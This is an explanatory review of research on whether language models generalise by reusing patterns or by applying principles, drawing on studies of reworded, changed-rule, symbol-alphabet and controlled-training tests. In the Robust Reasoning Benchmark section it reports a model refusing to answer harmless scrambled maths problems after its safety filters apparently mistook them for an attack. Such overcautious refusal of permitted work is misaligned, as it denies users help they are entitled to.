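*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects to using efficiency as the criterion because it can differ greatly between the early and late stages of learning. The paper adds that a definition based on efficiency alone might encourage progress only in efficient learning and not on tasks that matter to people.

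A system can also learn efficiently without learning a principle. In Chollet's example of labelled points on a line, a learner sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if greater than zero", but the next point, −0.1, is true, so the rule fails. A program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Here pattern reuse generalises better than that rule. The number of examples a system needed would not show whether it had applied a rule or reused a pattern.

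### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

Wrong answers are ambiguous too. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether a child understands that other people can believe things that aren't true. A child may fail because she misunderstood the wording of the question. Similarly, a base model may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

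Language models' trouble with counting the letters in "strawberry" may be a case of this kind. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) explains that a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. The failure is then closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. But an explanation that excuses a failure in this way has to be better than the simpler explanation that the model lacks the ability.

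In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) turn the distinction into a test. They gave models shuffled statements, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", about up to 1,024 people in a line, and asked about the order of the two people at the ends. Each problem had a second version that reversed the wording of some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") without changing the answer. A model that can reliably apply the ordering rule should get both versions right. With 1,024 people, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original problems correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind", its accuracy on the original problems across all lengths fell from 93.1% to 70.9%.

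Performance can fall far short of competence. GPT-5.4, a later model, got 77.1% of the original problems right when it answered without reasoning first, and 99.9% at high reasoning effort. Its weights were presumably the same, so a tester who had tried only the first setting would have badly underestimated it. On problems with 2,048 people, it got 94.0% of the original versions right at high effort, but only 65.0% of the reworded ones. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented the 2,048-person problems, so length may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

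A model could score even 99.9% without linking the statements into a chain, because the person at the front of the line appears in only one statement, and that statement is enough to work out the answer. Jiang and Zhai point out this shortcut and accept that success supports a claim only about the range they tested. Varied wording makes both kinds of mistake less likely. Burnell and colleagues similarly want several tasks in different formats for each faculty, because the quirks of a single format can raise or lower a score.

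### Is there a sharp threshold?

In 2023 the AI alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argued, by analogy with Turing-completeness, that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. A system for manipulating symbols is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. If a system falls just short of this, some computations remain beyond it however much memory it gets.

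Ruthenis sees a similar divide between minds. The world is too large for any agent to represent in full, so agents have to work with simplified descriptions, which follow different rules. A ball, for example, doesn't behave like the particles it consists of. Nobody knows in advance what the next useful description will look like, so a generally capable agent must be able to construct any description and to plan with whatever it constructs. Someone who had forgotten noughts and crosses could read the rules and see that the centre square is a good move before playing. Without general planning, Ruthenis argues, a mind would have to learn this by practice. On this account, people have both abilities, and their understanding is limited only by memory and time, which pen and paper can ease.

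Ruthenis thought that the language models of 2023 lacked general ability and relied instead on an enormous stock of ready-made methods, using the prompt to fill in the details. Ruthenis conceded that the difference would be hard to detect from a system's behaviour, since a large enough stock covers almost any test, and a new general ability might at first be too weak to matter. But Ruthenis expected the ability itself to form abruptly, as some changes during training do.

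This proposed threshold lies between applying known principles and working out new ones, so it differs from the line between pattern reuse and principle transfer. A model that learned a general carrying rule in training and now applies it in base 7 shows principle transfer, but Ruthenis would say it is still using a ready-made method.

Some critics accept that such thresholds exist but think they are very low. A machine with a single instruction can be Turing-complete, and so can a row of cells that follow one short rule. Ordinary computers passed this threshold decades ago, and combining them with general planning programs did not bring a leap in ability. These critics attribute the gap between humans and other animals to knowledge that people have accumulated through language and culture, and they expect AI to improve by accumulating better content too. Ruthenis replies that language and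 culture already depend on the general ability, and that this ability is useful only to a system with a rich model of the world, which early AI systems lacked.

Other critics think the property could be all-or-nothing while the traits underlying it grow gradually. One compares this to the sum $a + ar + ar^2 + \dots$, which equals $a/(1-r)$ when $r$ is between 0 and 1. The sum is $2a$ when $r$ is 0.5, $5a$ at 0.8, $10a$ at 0.9, and infinite at 1. The boundary at 1 is real, but $r$ can reach it in small equal steps, and the sum visibly climbs well before then.

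Chollet also denies that general intelligence is binary, and argues that even human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. Ruthenis could answer that people would manage with enough time and paper, so the claim is hard to test. A sudden rise in on-the-spot reasoning from one model to the next would favour a threshold, and a steady rise would favour gradual growth. Hendrycks and colleagues found a rise between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the two models were released two years apart, so we can't tell whether it was sudden or steady.

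The three levels are sharply distinct only when a system uses a single process. A table of sums and a correct adding program differ in kind, but a trained network may combine remembered answers with a rule that works only for numbers up to a certain length. It makes more sense to ask how much of such a network's success each process explains, and how that changes as test cases get further from the training cases, than to assign the network one level.

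### One scale or many?

A scale without steps would still put AI systems in a single order. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress as a rise in one hypothetical score, an agent's expected performance over all computable tasks or some other very broad set. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any such order is arbitrary. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To turn this into a number, someone has to list the kinds and decide how much each one counts. Another equally reasonable list would produce a very different number. For the same reason, they see no sharp break between narrow and general systems.

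Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with weaknesses and errors that are rare in people. Their main example is image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes that no human would notice. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers responded consistently to features of the images that people cannot see, which counts against critics who take the mislabelling as proof that classifiers understand nothing. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, neither a bizarre mistake nor an excellent IQ score proves how much general ability an AI system has.

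A language model that does well on one common benchmark usually does well on others. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a figure of 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. The usual range for human test batteries is 40–60%. On a set of four benchmarks, the figure was 92% among eight models from the year to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models specialised in reasoning. The drop could mean that models are becoming less alike in their strengths, but four models are too few to tell.

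Krakauer also warns against mistaking a statistical factor for a cause. Models may do well on many different tests because they have one general ability, but also because newer models are better at everything, because they all train on much the same text, or because their developers aim at the same benchmarks. A single ranking can therefore help predict benchmark scores without showing whether the higher-ranked models have better principles or just more patterns.

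### Does self-modification need principle transfer?

Self-modification, the third level, doesn't always build on the other two. In Chollet's formal scheme, every learning system, even one that only stores examples, has a function that updates its state after feedback. A system that saves solved sums to copy from later has therefore modified itself without applying any principle. A system could even improve its learning procedure blindly, by making random changes to how it learns and keeping the ones that raise its score, much as evolution does.

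The case is different when later tasks have little in common with earlier ones. Saved base-9 sums don't help in base 7, and random changes that helped with one kind of task may be useless for another. To choose a change in advance that will help with unfamiliar tasks, a system has to know something general about them. Self-modification that helps with very different tasks therefore probably depends on principle transfer.

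Researchers disagree about which ability comes first. Ruthenis holds that a system can keep improving through its own thinking only once it has general intelligence. Morris and colleagues instead call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality.

Principle transfer doesn't require a system to modify itself, because a model with fixed weights can apply a rule it learned in training. The developer's training program set those weights, so whether training counts as self-modification depends on what the system includes. Chollet counts the training program as part of the intelligent system and treats the finished network as its product, a "skill program". With that boundary, every trained network would be a case of self-modification, and the third level would no longer distinguish between them. The level is useful only if the system is the model in use together with its harness,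 and only if the changes are ones they make themselves.

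## How can a test tell a reused pattern from an applied principle?

A tester who can't look inside a model or search its training data can still change the questions. A useful change keeps the principle intact but makes a stored pattern misleading or useless. The table lists five such changes. Each has a confound, another cause that could produce the same scores.

| Change to the question | If the model reuses patterns | If it applies the principle | What could mimic the result |
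|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays level | Harder arithmetic, or chance |
| An irrelevant addition | The model works the addition into its answer | The model ignores it | The model takes the addition for a hint, as a person might |
| A changed rule | The model gives answers that fit the old rule | Accuracy stays nearly level | The model misunderstood the new rule, or the new task is harder |
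| Invented symbols | Accuracy falls as the symbols get less familiar | Accuracy stays level | The model loses track of the symbols' order |
| Problems written after the training data ends | Accuracy is lower than on older problems | Accuracy is the same on both | The new problems are harder, or close relatives of old ones hide a drop |

### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, mostly small open ones but also OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Changing only the names made little difference to average scores, but changing the numbers lowered them for most models. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was near the top of the range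 for the new versions, as would be expected if the originals had leaked into the training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o.

Mirzadeh and colleagues drew too strong a conclusion from these drops when they suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change. With just 100 original questions, chance can easily move a score of 85% by three or four points. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the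 eight models.

Długosz and colleagues then varied the prompt to find out why the eight models did worse. A small model called phi-2 did worse on the new versions when it did the arithmetic itself, but not when it wrote a Python program to do it. It had apparently found the right steps but made arithmetic mistakes. Only two models, Gemma-2 9B and Mathstral 7B, left the researchers with no explanation other than patterns learned in training, and even there they could not rule out extreme sensitivity to the format of the prompt. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier.

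*GSM-SEM* (2026) covers newer models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5. New names and numbers still lowered accuracy measurably across the group. The largest drops came from combining them with changes to the problem's meaning. But changing the meaning may also make the problem harder, so these larger drops are weaker evidence of pattern reuse.

### Irrelevant and false statements

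In another of Mirzadeh and colleagues' tests, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Adding irrelevant remarks like this lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by more than 65% in the worst case. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the remark usually didn't help, although some weaker models improved a lot.

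School word problems rarely contain useless numbers, so subtracting the five kiwis could be a pattern learned from such problems. It could also be a guess about what the questioner wanted. Children might make the same guess, but Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test any.

Stronger models seem less prone to this weakness. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the same 100 source problems, and only the performance of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems included irrelevant context.

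Models still have trouble with false statements. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models as agents on scientific tasks. GPT-5.6 scored 96% on the unaltered tasks but lost 31 points when a task contained an invalid premise. When the testers interfered with the data or statistical evidence, all eight models lost between 34 and 53 points of accuracy, yet they got almost as far through the steps of the task as before. They may have followed a familiar procedure without checking that it still applied. But they may also have trusted what the user told them, which is a different fault from lacking a principle.

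### A changed rule

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues changed one rule in each of 11 familiar tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, the leading models of 2023. A model might fail such a task because it hasn't understood the new rule, so they added a much easier control task whose answer still changes under that rule.

In base 9, for example, 25 + 36 is 62, not 61 as in base 10. The control task asks only which number comes next. The number after 28 is 30 in base 9, because there is no digit 9, whereas the number after 27 is 28 in both bases. A model that gets both kinds of question right can identify when to carry in base 9.

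When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it got 98.2% of 1,000 two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It got 90.0% of 200 control questions right. If that means it misunderstood base 9 one time in ten, and it got all of those sums wrong but otherwise added as well as in base 10, it would have scored 0.90 × 98.2%, or about 88%. Its actual score was about 50 points lower, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the drop.

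Difficulty doesn't explain it well either. Wu and colleagues concede that base 9 might be slightly harder than base 10, because the answers have more digits on average. But base 16 needs six extra digit symbols, and GPT-4 scored 74.0% there. Programmers often use base 16 and rarely use base 9, so the scores follow familiarity more closely than difficulty.

GPT-4 was 87.8% accurate at judging whether chess openings were legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting places, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though it correctly answered every control question about the new starting positions. On logic problems with premises that contradict common sense, its accuracy fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%.

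GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples, so some of its failures came from not using an ability that it had or could quickly pick up. Wu and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap, since GPT-4 scored 99.9% in base 10 with the same number of examples. But models that did better on the familiar version of a task usually did better on the changed version too. This suggests that some of what they had learned carried over, and Wu and colleagues don't conclude that models only recite.

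A later model's success on these tasks would be hard to interpret, because Wu and colleagues published their test data and developers may have trained on it. Another objection is that people also do badly under unfamiliar rules. Wu and colleagues suppose that people would adapt given enough time, but did not test this.

### Unfamiliar alphabets

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on letter-string puzzles, such as "If 'a b' changes to 'a c', what does 'g h' change to?" Most people answer "g i", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The answer "g c" is also defensible, since it copies the change literally, but the researchers counted it as wrong.

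Stevenson and colleagues tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024, running each model about 55 times. The test had five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, five in the Greek alphabet to test near transfer, and five in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols to test far transfer. The invented alphabet includes the run `@ % ! ^ # ~`, so if `@ %` changes to `@ !`, then `^ #` should change to `^ ~`. People and models saw the whole alphabet in order. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

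| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did no better than most of the models with the Latin alphabet, but they did just as well with symbols as with letters, while every model did worse with symbols. So people don't fail in the same way as the models under this kind of change.

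Two control tasks help to explain the models' failures. One asked which symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did well at this in all three alphabets, so its trouble with the puzzles can't come from not knowing the order. Llama did badly at it with the invented symbols, so its 27% may come from losing track of the order. The other task tested each rule separately and found that the models could transfer only some of them. All four could repeat a symbol in any alphabet, but in the invented one they had trouble moving backwards or two places forwards.

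Stevenson and colleagues also tried putting the symbols in the order of their Unicode values, the numbers computers use to encode characters. In this smaller test, Claude 3.5's score rose from 40% to 72%, matching its score in Greek, while GPT-4o's stayed at 60%. Claude may have been relying on an order it already knew.

The models may have had the right rule but lacked a reliable way to count along an unfamiliar list. Stevenson and colleagues cite work by Taylor Webb and colleagues in which GPT-4 solved puzzles with unfamiliar alphabets by writing and running code that gave each letter a number. Children don't solve the puzzles this way, but the code wouldn't help a model that hadn't understood the puzzle.

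The study is small, with five puzzles per alphabet and children from a single school. It also limited the models' answers to ten tokens, which left no room to reason step by step. The results show that the models of 2024 could not do this without such reasoning, but not how a 2026 model would perform with it.

### New problems and old ones in disguise

A contamination check compares a model's scores on a well-known test with its scores on new problems of the same kind. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe GSM1K, which imitates the style and difficulty of GSM8K to expose models that have merely fitted GSM8K. GSM1K isn't public, which should help keep it out of training data. Testers can also use problems written after a model's training data ends. If the new problems are as hard as the old ones, a model that has memorised old answers should do worse on them.

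If a test question was written after a model's training data was collected, the model can't have seen a copy of it, but it may have seen an older question with the same solution, like those that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's training data. Good scores on new problems therefore show that a model isn't recalling the answers, but it may still be combining solutions to similar problems. Problems also don't stay new. The 2025 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, were new to the models of 2024 but could be in the training data of models released in 2026.

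*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguised AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards or writing the text in zigzags on a grid. The prompt explained how to undo every disguise except the simplest. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two of the open models. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

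Much of the drop in scores came from trouble reading the text rather than doing the mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns. A high score on this test doesn't prove that a model applied a principle either, because the disguises leave the answer unchanged. A model that unscrambles a problem and recognises it can still recall the answer, whereas in base 9 a recalled answer would usually be wrong.

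A model that copes with one kind of change to a problem may still fail on another. GPT-5.4 did well on Golikov and colleagues' test, but rewording the statements in Jiang and Zhai's longest ordering problems lowered its score sharply. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) uses more demanding edits of olympiad-style problems. Some move the same mathematics to a different subject, and others exploit expert knowledge of a problem's conventions and unstated assumptions. Such edits lowered leading models' accuracy on particular problems. The published cases are examples, so they show that these failures exist but not how common they are.

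### Having a rule and following it

A puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke shows a limit on what any of these tests can prove. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. All their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an invented operation that gives the normal sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Their past answers don't settle whether 68 "plus" 57 should be 125 or 5.

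*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the puzzle to language models. A good score, even on unfamiliar cases, doesn't establish that a model has the general rule. The same is true of people, so the puzzle alone can't show that models lack something people have.

Barman and colleagues tested ten open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. None was among the leading models when the study appeared in October 2026. The researchers also limited answer length and switched off the Qwen models' thinking mode, which probably lowered the scores.

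One test of abstraction used 214 pairs of word problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The model received a letter for each quantity and had to write a formula for her daily income, $(a-b-c)d$. It then had to apply its own formula to the second problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for 17 dollars each, for a total of 3,485 dollars. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the second problem of each pair directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to write and apply a formula.

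The next test kept the formulas and used numbers of up to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the problems. It answered 181 of these correctly with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with the very large ones. Llama-3.1-70B's overall accuracy fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the right formula more than 85% of the time. These models mostly applied the right principle but failed at the arithmetic.

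Correct answers can be just as misleading. Barman and colleagues stated a geometrical rule, such as the condition for three points to lie on a line, and asked 500 yes-or-no questions about it. OLMo-2 32B got 57.4% right, not much better than guessing, and gave sound working for only 17.6%.

Finally, they supplied a rule for adding two numbers one column at a time and asked for a record of every step, using 100 sums of each length. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers. A model that follows the rule can still show a drop like this if it has the same small chance of a slip in every column. An accuracy of 90% over five columns would then become $0.9^7$, or about 48%, over 35, which is not far above Qwen3-32B's result. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero, where the same calculation gives 25%, so random slips at a steady rate can't explain its results.

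The recorded steps are stronger evidence than the scores. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct answers to the five-digit sums, only 24 came with correct steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote down a zero for every column, so its steps led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460. It was not following the rule it had been given, but it may have been using another method of addition it had learned in training.

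## How far does learning carry when the training data are controlled?

Qwen3-32B sometimes reached the correct sum without following the rule in its prompt, perhaps because it had learned another method of addition in training. Checking this would require knowing which sums and explanations of addition the training data contained. Tests of finished models nearly always have this problem. Researchers can avoid much of it by choosing the training examples themselves.

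The usual design compares a model with a copy saved before the extra training. Suppose a team trains a model on 64 problems, then gives the same test to the trained model and the saved copy. Both went through the same pretraining, so a difference in their scores that is too large to be chance must come from the extra training. The team also knows how each test problem relates to the training problems because it designed that relation. It can then change one thing, such as the training method, and repeat the experiment.

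This design doesn't remove the influence of pretraining, since the 64 problems might only bring out an ability the model already had. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on artificial data, so they know everything the models have seen. This makes it easier to tell what caused a result, but the result may not apply to a large model trained on trillions of tokens of text.

### One lesson at five distances

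Zhang and colleagues used their graded scale of programming problems, the Generalization Spectrum, to measure how far learning carries. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, on 64 "seed" problems from CodeForces, choosing ones that the model usually failed but could solve at least once in eight attempts.

In one seed problem, a girl has to cross a maze two cells wide while cells keep switching between solid ground and lava. After each switch, the program has to report whether a safe path remains. Zhang and colleagues tested what the model had learned at five distances:

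- *Exact recall.* The same problem, with a solution in Python as in training.
- *New language.* The same problem, with a solution in C++.
- *New story.* A maintenance trolley has to cross two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen. The logic, the input format and the test cases stay the same.
- *Same family.* A different problem about finding paths, which asks for the smallest number of buses needed to get from one city to another.
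- *Unrelated.* A recent problem chosen without regard to the seed.

GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories. Gemini 3 Pro then solved each retold problem without seeing the original, and the researchers checked its program against the original test cases.

If $r_i(M)$ is the share of attempts that the untrained model $M$ gets right at distance $i$, and $r_i(M_S)$ is the share for the same model after learning from the seeds $S$, the gain is

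$$\mathrm{Gain}(i) = r_i(M_S) - r_i(M)$$

A model that starts at 0.9 can gain at most 0.1, so Zhang and colleagues also divide the gain by the room for improvement, $1 - r_i(M)$.

Models trained with different methods learn the seed problems at different speeds, and a model that has learned more of them has more to generalise from. Comparing models at the end of training would therefore confuse how much each had learned with how far it generalised. Zhang and colleagues instead saved copies throughout training and compared those with equal scores on the seed problems, which they call a matched-memorisation comparison. The table shows the copies that scored about 0.7.

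| Training | Exact recall | New language | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| RL | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Fine-tuning on reference solutions gained 0.20 when only the programming language changed, about 26% of the possible improvement. It gained nothing when the story changed, and the model did slightly worse than before on the two most distant kinds of problem. RL, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, achieved about half the possible improvement in C++ and gained 0.14 with a new story.

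The errors help explain the difference. On average, 17.6% of the fine-tuned model's C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after RL, so copying Python solutions seems to have damaged the model's C++. To study the retold problems, the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify the failed attempts. On the original problems, fine-tuning reduced the number of attempts with the wrong kind of algorithm from 116 to 62, and RL reduced it to 44. On the retold problems, fine-tuning reduced the number only from 177 to 172, while RL reduced it to 125. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to choose the right algorithm when it recognised the wording of a problem, which is pattern reuse.

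RL's better score on the retold problems doesn't prove principle transfer, however, because the original Python program still passes every test. A model that recognises the old problem behind the new story can submit its old solution unchanged. Only the same-family problems require it to apply something it learned to a different problem. RL gained 0.08 on these and 0.12 on the unrelated problems. If the model had learned particular algorithms from the seeds, its score should have risen more on the same-family problems. RL probably made the model better at programming contests in general, although with 64 problems at each distance a difference of 0.04 could easily be chance.

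How far fine-tuning generalised also depended partly on where the training solutions came from, so it is too simple to say that fine-tuning memorises and RL generalises. On the two most distant kinds of problem, the model did as well after fine-tuning on its own correct solutions as it did after RL. Fine-tuning on solutions from a different model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave even worse results on those problems than fine-tuning on the reference solutions. RL kept a clear advantage at the nearer distances.

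Equal scores on the seeds don't guarantee equal memorisation either. RL doesn't train the model on reference solutions, so the model may reach 0.71 by getting better at such problems, while a model fine-tuned on reference solutions may reach it by storing answers. Fine-tuning also took 1,900 steps to reach this score, compared with 220 for RL.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that hints made the model learn faster but generalise less well to problems from the same family. They added pseudocode or the key idea of the solution to the problems during RL. The model reached a score of 0.6 on the seeds after 60 or 70 steps instead of 170, but at that point it scored 0.22 or 0.23 on same-family problems, compared with 0.33 after ordinary RL. A measure based only on how quickly a system learns its training tasks would have rated training with hints higher.

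RL's advantage on the more distant problems may not be reliable. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 256 seeds, RL still did better than fine-tuning on problems in C++ and, by a smaller margin, on problems with new stories, but the two methods had similar results on the more distant ones. They report the same pattern for a different model with eight billion parameters.

### Harder, combined and unconventional problems

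Zhang and colleagues varied how much a test problem had in common with a training problem. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, varied what the solver has to do with a method it has learned. They adapted three types of creativity described by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden:

- *Exploratory generalisation* extends a known method to harder cases. In training, the model counts the rectangles whose sides lie on the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon. In the test, the shape has twelve sides.
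- *Compositional generalisation* combines methods learned separately. The model practises finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$. These factorise into $(x^3-1)(x^2+1)$ and $(x^2-4)(x^2+1)$, so the answer is $x^2+1$.
- *Transformative generalisation* requires a different method because the familiar one fails or takes far too long. A training problem asks how many different five-letter words one can make from three *c*s, two *a*s and two *t*s, which the model can solve by going through the cases. The test asks for the number of words of length $n$ when there are $n-1$ copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases is hopeless for a general $n$. It is much easier to count all $3^n$ words and remove the three that use one letter throughout, which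 gives $3^n-3$.

Sun and colleagues wrote 40 problem templates in six areas of mathematics, from arithmetic to logic puzzles. Each template is a program that generates one kind of problem at a chosen difficulty and computes the answers. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, on about 1,000 problems for each experiment.

Exploratory gains were often large but varied between subjects. The model trained on problems at the two easiest levels. On one type of logic puzzle, where it started at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points on problems as hard as those in training and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. But on the hardest highest-common-factor problems, accuracy stayed at 3% even after training on the four easier levels.

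Combining skills was harder. Accuracy on problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 points from 13%, but such skills mostly did not carry over to problems that required two of them together. Gains on combined problems were typically about 6 points or less, and the polynomial problems described above did not improve. The best pairing gained 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced either skill in the best pairings with a related one, the gains shrank substantially, so the result depends on how well the particular skills fit together.

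On transformative problems, accuracy after RL was often zero. The largest gain was 10 points, and the model's working showed that it had still used the old method, which happened to work on some of the simpler problems. In one case, RL raised accuracy by 56 points on ordinary problems about the rank of a matrix (the number of its independent rows) but lowered it from 70% to 40% on the unconventional versions.

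A model that had learned the case-by-case method perfectly, as a general principle, would still fail a transformative problem if it couldn't think of another method. Failure on these problems therefore isn't evidence of pattern reuse. The problems test whether a system can find a new principle, which is closer to the threshold Ruthenis proposed than to the line between pattern reuse and principle transfer.

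The choice of problems may also partly explain the low gains. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) examined 100 of OMEGA's transformative problems using models of about the same size. The base model could already solve 42, and no version of the model could solve another 34. That left about 24 on which RL could have made a visible difference.

### Later results on OMEGA's three types

Later work has changed the conclusions about combined skills more than those about transformative problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, moved from mathematics to programming. One task was to write a program that simulates balls bouncing inside a container. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on six kinds of simulation separately, such as those with a rotating container or with gravity, using 1,000 problems of each kind.

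After RL, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of these features in ways it had not practised, up from almost none. The researchers suggest that programs are easier to combine than mathematical arguments, because a programmer can often join two working pieces of code. On harder versions of the same simulations, accuracy followed OMEGA's exploratory pattern, falling from 50–75% one step above the training difficulty to single digits at the hardest setting. Accuracy stayed near zero on transformative problems, including those involving special starting conditions that make a ball repeat the same path forever.

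The same study does show that RL can teach a model to do something it could not do before. Its evidence comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. Before RL, the model solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

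Ordinary RL failed too, because it had no successes to reward. The researchers began by giving partial credit for each test case that a factory handled correctly, and later rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model fully solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%. This counts against the view that RL only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. But the test puzzles came from the same family as the 742 training puzzles, so the result shows that the model learned a new method, not that it can switch methods unprompted. Partial credit also failed on a harder family of puzzles.

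Two studies suggest that a model needs the right preparation before RL can teach it to combine skills. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model whose pretraining contained only single operations scored 0% on tasks that combined two of them, and RL did not improve the score. RL helped when pretraining had included a modest share of combined tasks. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model scored 36.9% on the hardest test after fine-tuning taught it the component skills and RL then trained it to combine them. Fine-tuning directly on combined problems gave 10.5%, although it did better on tests closer to the training data.

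These results may explain why combination worked for the bouncing balls. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had probably seen many programs with several interacting parts in pretraining, even if none of them simulated these particular combinations. Controlling only the last stage of training can't rule out this earlier exposure.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) reports better results on OMEGA. After training on varied worked solutions and then RL, a model solved 45.4% of 500 problems that combine or transform skills, compared with 39.4% when the worked solutions were similar to one another. A problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. But the RL stage included other problems from the same out-of-distribution sets, so the improvement doesn't show that practice on conventional problems carries over to transformative ones. OMEGA's original finding therefore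 still stands for small models. Whether it applies to the leading models of 2026 is a separate question, because outsiders can't control how those models are trained.

### New maps and longer routes

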